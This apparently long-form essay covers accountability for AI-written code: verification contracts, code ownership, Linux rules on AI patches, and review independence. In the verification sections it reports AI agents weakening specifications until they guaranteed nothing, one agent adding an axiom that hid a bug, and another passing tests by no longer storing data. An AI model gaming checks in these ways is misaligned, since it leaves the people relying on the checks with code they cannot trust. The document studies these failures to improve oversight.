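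The software assumed that the horizontal value would fit in 16 bits. The project partners had agreed on this assumption, but the board found no justification for it in the source code, and the volume of other documents obscured the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The supplier followed its specification, including the instruction to shut down. The board in effect recommended a better contract, in which every mission-critical device would come with a declaration of the operating limits that its implementation imposes.

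Writing the limit down would have helped only if somebody had compared it with the trajectory. A check during the flight would have helped little by itself, because the computer did detect the error and its response destroyed the rocket. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, the project originally planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations but decided in 1992 to use software models instead. The board accepted the technical arguments for this decision but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation.

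### Mars Climate Orbiter and an unenforced requirement

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, even though its engineers had written down the relevant requirement. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft fired small thrusters from time to time to take momentum out of its spinning reaction wheels, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Ground software calculated the effect and wrote it to a file, which navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to work out the trajectory.

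The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software supplied pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so if a firing delivered 10 pound-seconds, the navigation software treated a push of 44.5 newton-seconds as one of 10. The file contained the number 10, and nothing about it looked wrong. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, because sunlight pushed on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array.

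The team had several chances to find the error. Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the files for the first four months. Within about a week of starting to use them in April 1999, they noticed something was wrong. But most of each push was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, where their measurements could barely detect it. The spacecraft also calculated the effect in the correct units and sent the result to Earth, but the navigators learned of this only long after launch. They raised the discrepancies informally and by email instead of filing formal reports, which somebody would have had to resolve.

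The navigators aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometers above Mars. By an hour before arrival, their estimate had fallen to as low as 110 kilometers. NASA thought the spacecraft could survive at 80 kilometers, but later calculations put the actual closest approach at about 57 kilometers.

Neither the programmers nor the testers had used the interface specification properly, according to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009). The investigators also found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test of the data. Such a test could have compared one file with the figures for a thruster firing in newton-seconds, and an error by a factor of more than four would have been obvious. Requiring a unit beside every number in the file might also have caught the error, as long as the receiving program rejected the wrong unit. In a statement soon after the loss, quoted in JPL's *Mars Climate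 Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, NASA blamed its failure to detect the error more than the error itself.

### Proofs in place of reading

Contracts are attractive for AI-written code because people could, in principle, read the contract instead of the code. The agent would supply a proof that its code satisfies the contract, and a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq would verify every step. Nobody would have to trust the agent or read the proof, which can be enormous.

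On small programs this now works most of the time. DafnyBench is a set of 782 programs, each with a specification, written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. When the benchmark came out, the best model could supply the missing proof annotations for 68% of the programs, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). In June 2026, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues) reported 92.7%.

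Larger programs are harder to verify because a change to one function can invalidate proofs elsewhere. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converted parts of 43 real code repositories into Lean projects with a total of 2,705 specifications. People reviewed the specifications, and agents had 90 minutes per project to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The programs were still modest in size, and the agent's median project had 65 lines of new code and 1,077 lines of proof. Newer models would probably do better.

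In the biggest results, AI proved properties of code that people had already written. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with a 6,657-line kernel. The work took 102 days and about 1.6 million lines of proof, roughly 240 per line of kernel code, and found 11 bugs in xv6. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A security property is a much narrower guarantee than full correctness, but it may be the one a library's users most want.

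The xv6 project depended on contracts between functions. Each function had its own specification file, and its proof relied only on the specifications of the functions it called. A separate file then checked that all these specifications matched, which is the comparison missing from the spoiler example. Kaashoek and Zeldovich adopted this arrangement partly because, when a function's specification and proof shared a file, agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it guaranteed nothing useful. One agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom (a statement the checker accepts without proof) that hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed.

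### Proving the wrong thing

If the contract is weak, "verified" can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems with an existing method that uses Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one benchmark, but only 5.3% of these had any postcondition. For the rest, it had proved things such as that the program would finish, but nothing general about whether the answer was right. The method's prompt didn't ask for postconditions, so the result is mostly a warning against reading 99.1% as the share of programs proved correct.

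A contract that includes a postcondition can still let incorrect code pass. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose postcondition requires only a result of at least 0. A function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass. In their own system, which tied every component to a written specification, 11 to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

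Tests let through many mistakes too. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the change passed the tests. A contract requiring the data to survive a restart would have ruled this out, but someone would have had to think to write down such an obvious requirement.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on 500 real bug reports. Claude Opus 4.8's fixes passed the hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which these fixes behaved differently from the fix the developers had accepted. Excluding the fixes for which they found such an input lowered the figure to 58.2%. Some of the differences may have been harmless, but probably not most of them.

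When Ma and colleagues gave the agent a correct formal specification, the share of fixes that passed the tests rose to about 95%. Less than half of the gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change. Asking the agent to write its own specification didn't help. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the most common fault was that they covered only part of the required behavior. At least for this model, a person who wants to accept code without reading it still has to make sure that the contract is right.

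The method used to build the benchmark is a good model for testing a contract. The correct program must satisfy the contract, and the old program with the bug must fail it. Then the tool makes small changes to the correct program, such as replacing one operator with another, and nearly all the altered versions should fail too. Finally, somebody tries to write a plainly wrong program that still satisfies the contract. An approver could do this last step for the list example in about a minute.

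### What contracts usually leave out

Timing is the most common omission in software contracts. In a few of the Vero projects, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one because it was easier to prove correct. The specifications covered only the results, so they allowed this. The xv6 theorem likewise restricts what the system may output but doesn't require it to output anything, so a kernel that hung forever would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it responded.

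Security is harder to express in a contract. A postcondition can require a function to return the right balance, but a function can return the right result and still leak information, for example by taking slightly longer when a password's first letter is correct. To rule that out, the contract has to require that an outsider can't tell apart two runs with different secrets. The xv6 proof doesn't yet cover leaks between programs. It also depends on a model of the processor, and the project found a bug in that model.

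Preconditions and postconditions can't express maintainability, since two programs with identical behavior can differ greatly in how easy they are to change. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 larger tasks, it failed on 22 because the developers' changes had no effect that a contract could detect. Most of those changes only renamed or moved code.

Messy code may matter less if agents can replace a part by writing a new one to the same contract. They can already redo proofs quickly. After each change to xv6, an agent repaired all the affected proofs within several hours. But other programs may have come to rely on behavior of the old part that was never in its contract, and the new part's proof won't cover that behavior.

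## Naming who answers for each part

When a replacement part meets its contract but still breaks another program, somebody has to decide whether to change the part, the program or the contract, and it is better to settle who decides before the failure happens. Engineering organizations therefore give each part an owner, the person or team who must approve any change to it and who gets called when it fails. Owners' commitments differ greatly between fields.

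### Four kinds of owner

A chip company divides its design into blocks, such as a memory controller, and assigns an engineer to own each one. The owner leads the writing of the block's RTL code, fixes its bugs and reports at each milestone whether it is ready. A different engineer usually answers for testing it. If the company bought the block, the engineer who connects it to the rest of the chip owns it, and she may have to answer for code she can't read, because some vendors encrypt it. In either case, the owner normally answers only to her employer.

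In software, the repository can enforce ownership. A project on GitHub can keep a file called CODEOWNERS with lines such as this:

`/payments/ @payments-team`

If a project requires approval from code owners, GitHub won't merge a change to the payments folder until someone on the team that owns it approves. Nobody can forget this step, but GitHub checks only that an approval exists. One member's approval can be enough, so an author in a hurry can ask whoever approves fastest. Some settings also let administrators bypass the rule.

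The Linux kernel relies more on custom. A file called MAINTAINERS lists the maintainers of each subsystem, who decide which proposed changes to accept. Linus Torvalds can overrule them or refuse their work. In 2025 he removed a file system, bcachefs, after repeated disputes with its maintainer about the rules for submitting changes.

US states license professional engineers, who take responsibility for the drawings for buildings and bridges by sealing them. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to seal work outside their competence or work not done under their direction and control. An engineer who coordinates an entire project may seal all its documents, but only if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have sealed their own segments. The coordinating engineer can then answer for how the segments fit together without claiming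 to have designed them all.

An engineer who seals drawings can lose their license over errors in other people's work. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed separate rods for the lower walkway, which doubled the load on a connection in the upper one, and nobody at the engineering firm calculated whether the connection could hold. Missouri revoked the licenses of both the project engineer and Jack Gillum, who had relied on other people's work when he sealed the drawings.

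Most engineers who design chips, aircraft or software never put a professional engineer's seal on their work, because US states generally exempt manufacturers' employees from licensing. Software engineers showed little interest in getting licensed. Their national licensing exam ended in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it in about six years.

### A Linux patch from its author to Torvalds

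Linux has one of the best public records of who handled each change. Suppose a developer fixes a wireless card driver that crashes when a laptop wakes from sleep. She runs a script to find the maintainers of the affected files, then emails them the patch and copies a public mailing list. According to the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, she must respond to reviewers' comments and, when a comment doesn't lead to a code change, should usually add a note for the next reviewer.

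After two revisions, a reviewer called Tom Oduya is satisfied. Lena Fischer, who maintains the wireless code, makes a small change of her own and accepts the patch. Its permanent description now ends like this, with the email addresses left out:

```
Signed-off-by: Ana Petrov
Reviewed-by: Tom Oduya
[Lena: moved the check into its own function]
Signed-off-by: Lena Fischer
```

The networking maintainers then pull Lena's patches into their own collection and ask Torvalds to pull the result into the main kernel. They sign the request cryptographically so that he can tell it came from them. Each pull takes in a whole batch of patches, which normally get no further sign-offs.

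Torvalds can't read every change he pulls. Linux 7.3 had taken in 18,533 changes by its seventh test version, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). That is about 300 a day over roughly two months. He depends on the maintainers much as Hardwig's physicists depended on each other. The Linux kernel documentation warns that pulling from a developer requires more trust than taking individual patches from a mailing list.

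### What a sign-off certifies

Each Signed-off-by line refers to a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin. The signer certifies one of the following:

- (a) They wrote the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the open source license given in the file.
- (b) It is based on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable open source license, and they have the right to submit it with modifications.
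- (c) Someone who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to them directly, and they haven't changed it.

Every signer also accepts (d), that the contribution and the record of it, including their name, are public and permanent.

Ana signs under (a). Lena changed the patch, so she signs under (b). She could have used (c) if she had passed it on unchanged. The note in brackets shows which part is hers. The documentation recommends such notes because silently editing a contributor's patch would "make him endorse your bugs".

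The Linux kernel project adopted the Developer Certificate of Origin in 2004, the year after the software company SCO sued IBM over claims that IBM had put SCO's Unix code into Linux. The certificate was meant to show where code came from and who had the right to contribute it, and none of its clauses covers whether the code works. The Signed-off-by line also shows that the signer helped write the patch or passed it along.

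Tom's Reviewed-by line gives more information about the patch's quality. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it means that he has done a technical review, is satisfied with the author's answers and knows of no problem that should keep the patch out. But he expressly does not guarantee that the patch will work as intended. A Tested-by line means that somebody tested the patch successfully in some environment. An Acked-by line, often from the maintainer of the affected code, means that the person named accepts the patch, perhaps after a lighter review and perhaps only for the part that concerns them.

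Nobody has certified that Ana's fix is correct, but if it corrupts data next year, an investigator will have three names and a public archive of what each person wrote at the time. This accountability is modest, but many companies with far more paperwork couldn't match it.

### Ownership and failures in Windows

Christian Bird, Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues tested whether ownership is associated with better software in *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011). For each of the thousands of compiled components in Windows Vista and Windows 7, they calculated the share of commits made by its most active developer and counted its minor contributors, the developers who had each made less than 5% of the commits. They then compared these figures with failures before and after release.

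Components with many minor contributors failed more often. In Windows Vista, the correlation between the number of minor contributors and failures was about 0.86 before release and 0.70 after it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Components whose top developer made a larger share of the contributions tended to fail less, with a correlation of about -0.49. In Windows 7, the correlation between minor contributors and failures after release was much weaker, at about 0.25. Large and frequently changed components attract both more people and more bugs, but the number of minor contributors still helped predict failures when the researchers controlled for size, complexity and the amount of change.

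Many of the minor contributors to a component were major contributors to another component that depended on it. They had presumably needed a change and made it themselves. Bird and colleagues recommended that experienced owners review these contributors' changes more carefully, which is roughly what a CODEOWNERS file enforces.

Later studies are mixed. Michaela Greiler and colleagues found a similar relationship in four Microsoft products in 2015. But in 2014, Matthieu Foucault and colleagues had found only a weak one in seven open-source Java projects, where a module's size mattered much more. Counting commits may also miss some of the people who know the code. Patanamon Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) found that most developers involved with a module in the open-source systems Qt and OpenStack had reviewed changes to it but written none. Modules with a larger proportion of reviewers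 who lacked expertise were more likely to have defects after release.

All of this is correlation, so adding a name to a file may not reduce bugs. The number of bugs seems to depend on whether the people who change a part, or approve changes to it, know it well. AI makes that knowledge harder to measure. A developer whose agent has written 80% of a component would count as its main owner in Bird's study, even if she knew no more about it than an occasional contributor.

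### People, teams and departures

A single owner is easy to find and question, but takes vacations and eventually leaves. A team lasts longer but risks the problem of many hands, where everyone assumes someone else read the change. A common compromise is to make a team the owner but require a named member to approve each change, so that one person is accountable for the approval. Another named member is on call for failures.

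Departures are dangerous because a component can still have a named owner after the person who understood it has left. In 2010, Audris Mockus found that recent departures from a large software project were associated with a higher chance of customers reporting defects. A company can reassign every file on the day someone leaves, which gives the new owner authority at once, but she may need months to learn the code well enough to answer for it. Linux maintainers can mark a subsystem as an orphan in the MAINTAINERS file, which at least warns everyone that nobody is looking after it.

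Handing a part to the first volunteer can be worse than leaving it without an owner. The compression library xz, which many Linux systems use, had one overworked maintainer. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed helpfully for about two years, gained control over releases, and in 2024 added a hidden back door that could have let attackers into computers around the world. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it by chance while investigating why logins had become slightly slower.

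An owner also needs the power to stop the work by refusing to approve it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that the cold might stop the rubber seals from working. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. His superior signed it instead, and the seven astronauts died the next day. If managers can go to another signer whenever the owner says no, the part has no real owner. Company employees who approve designs for the Federal Aviation Administration can face similar pressure.

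### The kernel's rules for AI

Linux developers had to decide what a human sign-off means on code that a person didn't write. Corbet (2025) reported in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that in August 2025 Steven Rostedt suggested documenting that a sign-off also shows that the submitter understands the code and can fix it. Al Viro wanted somebody "able to handle active questioning" about every patch, which is close to Bovens's definition of accountability. David Hildenbrand worried that contributors who couldn't explain their patches would pass his questions on to the tool.

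At a summit late that year, maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting rule came out with Linux 7.0. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding Signed-off-by lines, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, check its licensing, sign it and take full responsibility for it. An agent that finds a bug must try to reproduce it and report anything it couldn't test, and it must not send anything itself.

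The certificate's text stayed the same, so a signature still doesn't certify understanding. A separate document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, sets the rule that contributors should not submit anything they can't understand and defend. If they do, maintainers may reject the patches without a detailed review. Linux Pro Magazine (2026) reported that maintainers of the kernel's staging area, where many newcomers start with simple cleanups, now reject all AI-generated patches.

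Developers found it harder to agree on how to record the AI's part. Under the kernel documentation for Linux 7.0, contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag that named the tool and the exact model. In July 2026 Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), objecting that the original gave companies free advertising. At least one maintainer was already removing the tags. In October Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement. Linuxiac reported that only about 10% of the changes in Linux 7.3 carried the tag, and developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Torvalds opposed any restriction on tools and argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

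The current rule no longer mentions the tag, but the guidelines still ask contributors to disclose their tools in changelogs and in cover letters, the emails that introduce sets of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that developers now prefer the cover letter. Cover letters don't automatically become part of the code's permanent history, so it will be harder to find every patch that a faulty tool helped to write. But only a tenth of changes carried tags, so searching by tag would have missed most of those patches anyway.

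Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel project has also started using AI to review patches. Even so, in May 2026 a developer edited the kernel documentation to make clear that a "reviewer" is a person.

### Terms of service and the missing record

Companies that sell coding agents also put the responsibility on the human. In a study that Farrag and Saber summarize, Christoph Treude read 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. Providers gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness, no matter how much of the work the agent did alone. This is reasonable when a tool suggests a line and a programmer accepts it, but less so when an agent writes 3,000 lines overnight. Treude suggested tying responsibility to specific events in the work.

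Farrag and Saber took up the suggestion by examining 121 documents, including manuals for four coding agents, descriptions of the controls that limit them, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They followed a code change through nine events, from assigning the task through review, approval and merging to deployment. For each event they asked who may act, who acted, who must check the work, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

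They found no description of any record showing that the user had carried out the checks the terms require. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, is the clearest example. Its terms make users responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, but it also offers a feature that approves a change if it judges the risk to be below a threshold the customer has set. There may be no legal contradiction, since people can remain responsible for duties they hand to a machine. But the approval looks the same whether a person or the tool made the judgement, so an investigator can't tell from it whether anyone read the code.

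GitHub is stricter in one respect, because its cloud agent can't approve or merge changes. GitHub's terms also require individual users to review, test and validate AI output, but Farrag and Saber found no such duty in three documents that apply to large customers.

The study covers what companies publish but not what their customers do, and readers can easily miss a sentence in so many pages. Other readers refuted five of the eight claims Farrag and Saber had made about what was missing from the documentation. Still, an organization can fill this gap with little effort by having approvers write down what they checked and what they took on trust. If a tool approves changes automatically, the record should name whoever set the threshold.

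### Naming a person who lacks control

Developers mostly accept that they answer for their agents' code. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, found that accountability rested firmly with humans among four prominent early adopters in 2025. Their 2026 survey of developers suggests this is still basically true, although agents now do much more of the work. Two philosophical objections suggest that these developers may be accepting too much accountability.

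In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap created by machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. A learning system's behavior depends on its training and experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. The machine can't bear responsibility either, so there may be nobody we can fairly blame. On this view, naming someone to answer for the agent's work doesn't close the gap, because it gives that person no more control over the agent.

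Madeleine Clare Elish objects that, in practice, the human nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had designed the system, switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and assigned one person to watch the car alone for hours.

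The best reply is that a named person has a reason to refuse what she can't vouch for. A code approver also has more time than the safety driver, who had seconds to react. The code doesn't change while she reads it, and she can demand more tests, ask for a smaller change or reject it. She doesn't need to predict what the agent will write, because she controls whether its work goes any further. This answers much of Matthias's objection for code that waits for approval. It doesn't help when an agent acts directly on a running system, for example by deleting a database before anyone can review the action. In that case, the person to name is whoever gave the agent that access.

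The reply to Elish depends on how the organization treats refusals. Suppose an engineer has 400 agent-written changes to approve by Friday and can understand only 40 of them. If she can send back the other 360 without hurting her career, the company learns how many changes its engineers can understand well enough to approve in a week, and can hire reviewers or slow the agents down. If she would lose her job for refusing, naming her only settles in advance whom to blame, and the manager who set the deadline should answer for those 360 changes. An outsider can get some idea of which kind of company this is by asking how many changes the owners refused last year and what happened to the people who refused them.

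## Making reviews independent and informed

An owner who refuses every change she can't understand will still approve some bad changes that she thinks she understands. Most organizations therefore have someone other than the author review each change, and they send risky changes to several reviewers in turn. A later reviewer helps only if she has a real chance of catching a mistake that the earlier reviewers missed. She has to know enough to recognize it, and she can't depend on the same information or assumptions that misled them. If she approves a change because two colleagues already have, her review doesn't make it any safer.

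DO-178C requires some checks on critical aircraft software to be independent of the author, and chip companies often ask a second designer to review a block. But most research on what reviewers find comes from ordinary software.

### What reviewers find in human-written code

Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers then sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% were about defects, and most of these pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement. Six comments raised a high-level problem and five concerned security. Suggestions for tidier or more readable code were twice as common as comments about defects.

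Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, also drew on Microsoft's experience and reported that about 15% of review comments were about possible defects. This figure doesn't support their title. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, points out that the share of comments about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. If a reviewer finds all three bugs in a change and also makes 17 comments about style, only 15% of the comments are about defects.

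Both studies give better evidence about which reviewers give useful feedback. The developers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said that the hardest part of a review was understanding the change and the reason for it. 82% of survey respondents said that reviewers who already knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Czerwonka and colleagues found that developers considered only 33% of the comments on their changes useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code. By the reviewer's third time there, the figure was about 67%. Comments were also less useful when a change touched 20 or more files.

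Google reviews code quickly. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analyzed nine million reviewed changes at the company. More than 80% needed at most one round of comments, and 70% went into the codebase within a day of the author asking for a review. That speed may be reasonable because the median change altered only 24 lines, but it would be alarming for the 3,000 lines an AI agent can write overnight.

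*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) examined defects found after release in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Components had more defects when fewer of their changes were reviewed, when reviewers took little part in the discussion, or when reviewers lacked expertise. The researchers estimated that low participation could mean up to five extra defects in a component. Teams that discuss changes properly may also be more careful in other ways, so better reviews may not account for the whole difference.

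All these studies cover code that people wrote before coding agents existed. Reviewers could walk over to the author's desk and ask what a change was for, and many at Microsoft did.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults and each of two reviewers misses 20. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 80% of the faults the first one missed, the same share she catches overall, so 4 faults get past both.

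Real reviewers tend to miss the same faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two AI models that check the same claims, and it works equally well for two people. The share of faults that both miss is:

`p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))`

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of faults that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. If both miss 20%, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. With a correlation of 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, so 12 of every 100 faults get past both reviewers.

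| Correlation | Faults both reviewers miss | Faults the second reviewer adds to the first one's catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Honest reviewers who never speak to each other can easily have a correlation of 0.5 in which faults they miss. Suppose that only someone who has read a certain document could spot 11 of the 100 faults, and neither reviewer has read it. Each reviewer misses those 11 and about 9 of the other 89 at random, for a total of about 20. Both therefore miss the same 11 and, by chance, about one more. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help with the 11 unless one of them had read the document.

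An organization can estimate how often each reviewer misses a fault, and how often two reviewers miss the same one, by planting known faults in copies of real changes. These estimates will probably be too optimistic, because whoever plants the faults is unlikely to think of ones that nobody in the organization would notice.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

The best-known test of independence was done on programs, but the same reasoning applies to reviewers. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. The versions in effect check each other, which works well if they rarely fail on the same input.

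In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time.

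But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but can give wrong answers with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

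The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had involved. The original paper concluded only that a calculation that assumes independence will overestimate the benefit of using several versions, which may still be better than one.

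In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but three points almost in a line fit inside a much smaller one. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

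Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very unreliable program inflated the first figure by causing more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting works well against mistakes peculiar to one program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for causes that could make every redundant part fail and design against them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. A manager can do the same with reviewers. For the ground-spoiler software, one reviewer could write tests from the requirements without seeing the code, another could check the timing against the sensor's contract, and a pilot could read the definition of "touchdown". These reviewers would be much less likely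 to miss the same errors than three programmers who all read the same code.

### Reviewers who expect questions

Reviewers can also lose independence by trying to please someone. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of the psychological research, found that having to justify a judgement often doesn't improve it. People tend to move toward their audience's view when they know what it is. If they find out only after making a decision that they must explain it, they tend to defend it.

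Accountability made people think more carefully and self-critically only when they knew, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to someone whose views they didn't know. That person also had to be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached their judgement than in a particular result. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, so it may not fully apply to workplaces, where reviewers may have career interests such as promotion.

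Common review practice breaks several of these conditions. A reviewer often sees that the team's most senior engineer has already approved a change, and she knows her manager wants it released by Friday. If nobody questions her approval until something fails, she has a strong reason to defend it. An organization could hide earlier reviewers' decisions until she has recorded her own. It could also tell reviewers in advance that an engineer from another team will pick some approvals at random and ask the reviewers how they decided.

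### When approval becomes a ritual

Even a knowledgeable and independent reviewer needs time. Romanchuk and Bondar's model of the responsibility vacuum uses two rates. G is the rate at which decisions that need approval arrive, and H is the rate at which a person can understand them. Suppose a developer has three hours a week for reviews and needs 15 minutes to understand a change, so H is 12 changes a week. If agents send her 60 in a week, she has three minutes for each.

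As long as G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand what she approves. When G is far greater, Romanchuk and Bondar argue, she relies on substitutes such as a green mark showing that the automated tests passed. They call this ritual review, meaning that her approval no longer depends on her understanding. They expect it to begin abruptly once the ratio of G to H passes some threshold, because she needs a minimum amount of time to work out what a change does at all.

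They also argue that adding automated checks can make matters worse. A green mark takes a second to read, so a reviewer short of time will look at more marks and less code. Some marks may mean very little. In one of their examples, a program accepts the words "tests: pass" in the agent's report as proof that somebody ran the tests.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data for this conceptual model and don't estimate the threshold. The abrupt change seems doubtful as a general rule, because a reviewer with 60 changes could read the 12 riskiest properly instead of giving each one three minutes. Automated checks can also save her time by catching trivial errors before she starts. The longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found don't look like ritual, although some teams may well have stopped reading.

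Approval records don't show whether a review was only a formality, and some don't show whether the reviewer approved the change. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's audit log, as documented, records that someone submitted a review but not their verdict. To detect reviews that are only a formality, a manager could look for large changes that reviewers approved within minutes, or test whether reviewers still catch planted faults in a busy week.

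Romanchuk and Bondar describe three options. A company can slow the agents down until reviewers can keep up. It can make someone answer for a whole batch of changes or a whole system instead of for each change. Or it can let the system act alone and accept liability as an organization, which they admit gives up individual responsibility.

### Reviewing AI-written changes

Developers expected to do more reviewing even before agents became so common. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson. The developers' median estimate of their review time was three hours a week. Over the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on reviews and 23% expected to spend less. Several worried about AI reviewing AI-written code, and one thought a model wouldn't catch its own mistakes.

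Many AI-written changes need a careful review. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison. Benchmark tasks are probably harder than most daily work. But if half the changes in a real queue were unfit to merge, two reviewers who each passed 20% of the bad ones, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, would both pass about 6 bad changes in every 100 submitted.

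AI can help people review code, though perhaps not in finding the faults that matter most. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI-written changes go through more rounds of review than human-written ones, and that reviewers with AI assistance report more minor problems but no more serious ones. In one such experiment, Rosalia Tufano and colleagues gave some of 29 expert reviewers an AI-generated review to start from. These reviewers tended to focus on the code the AI had flagged, and they saved no time. Reading the AI's comments first makes a reviewer less independent, so it is probably better to show them to her after she has done her own review.

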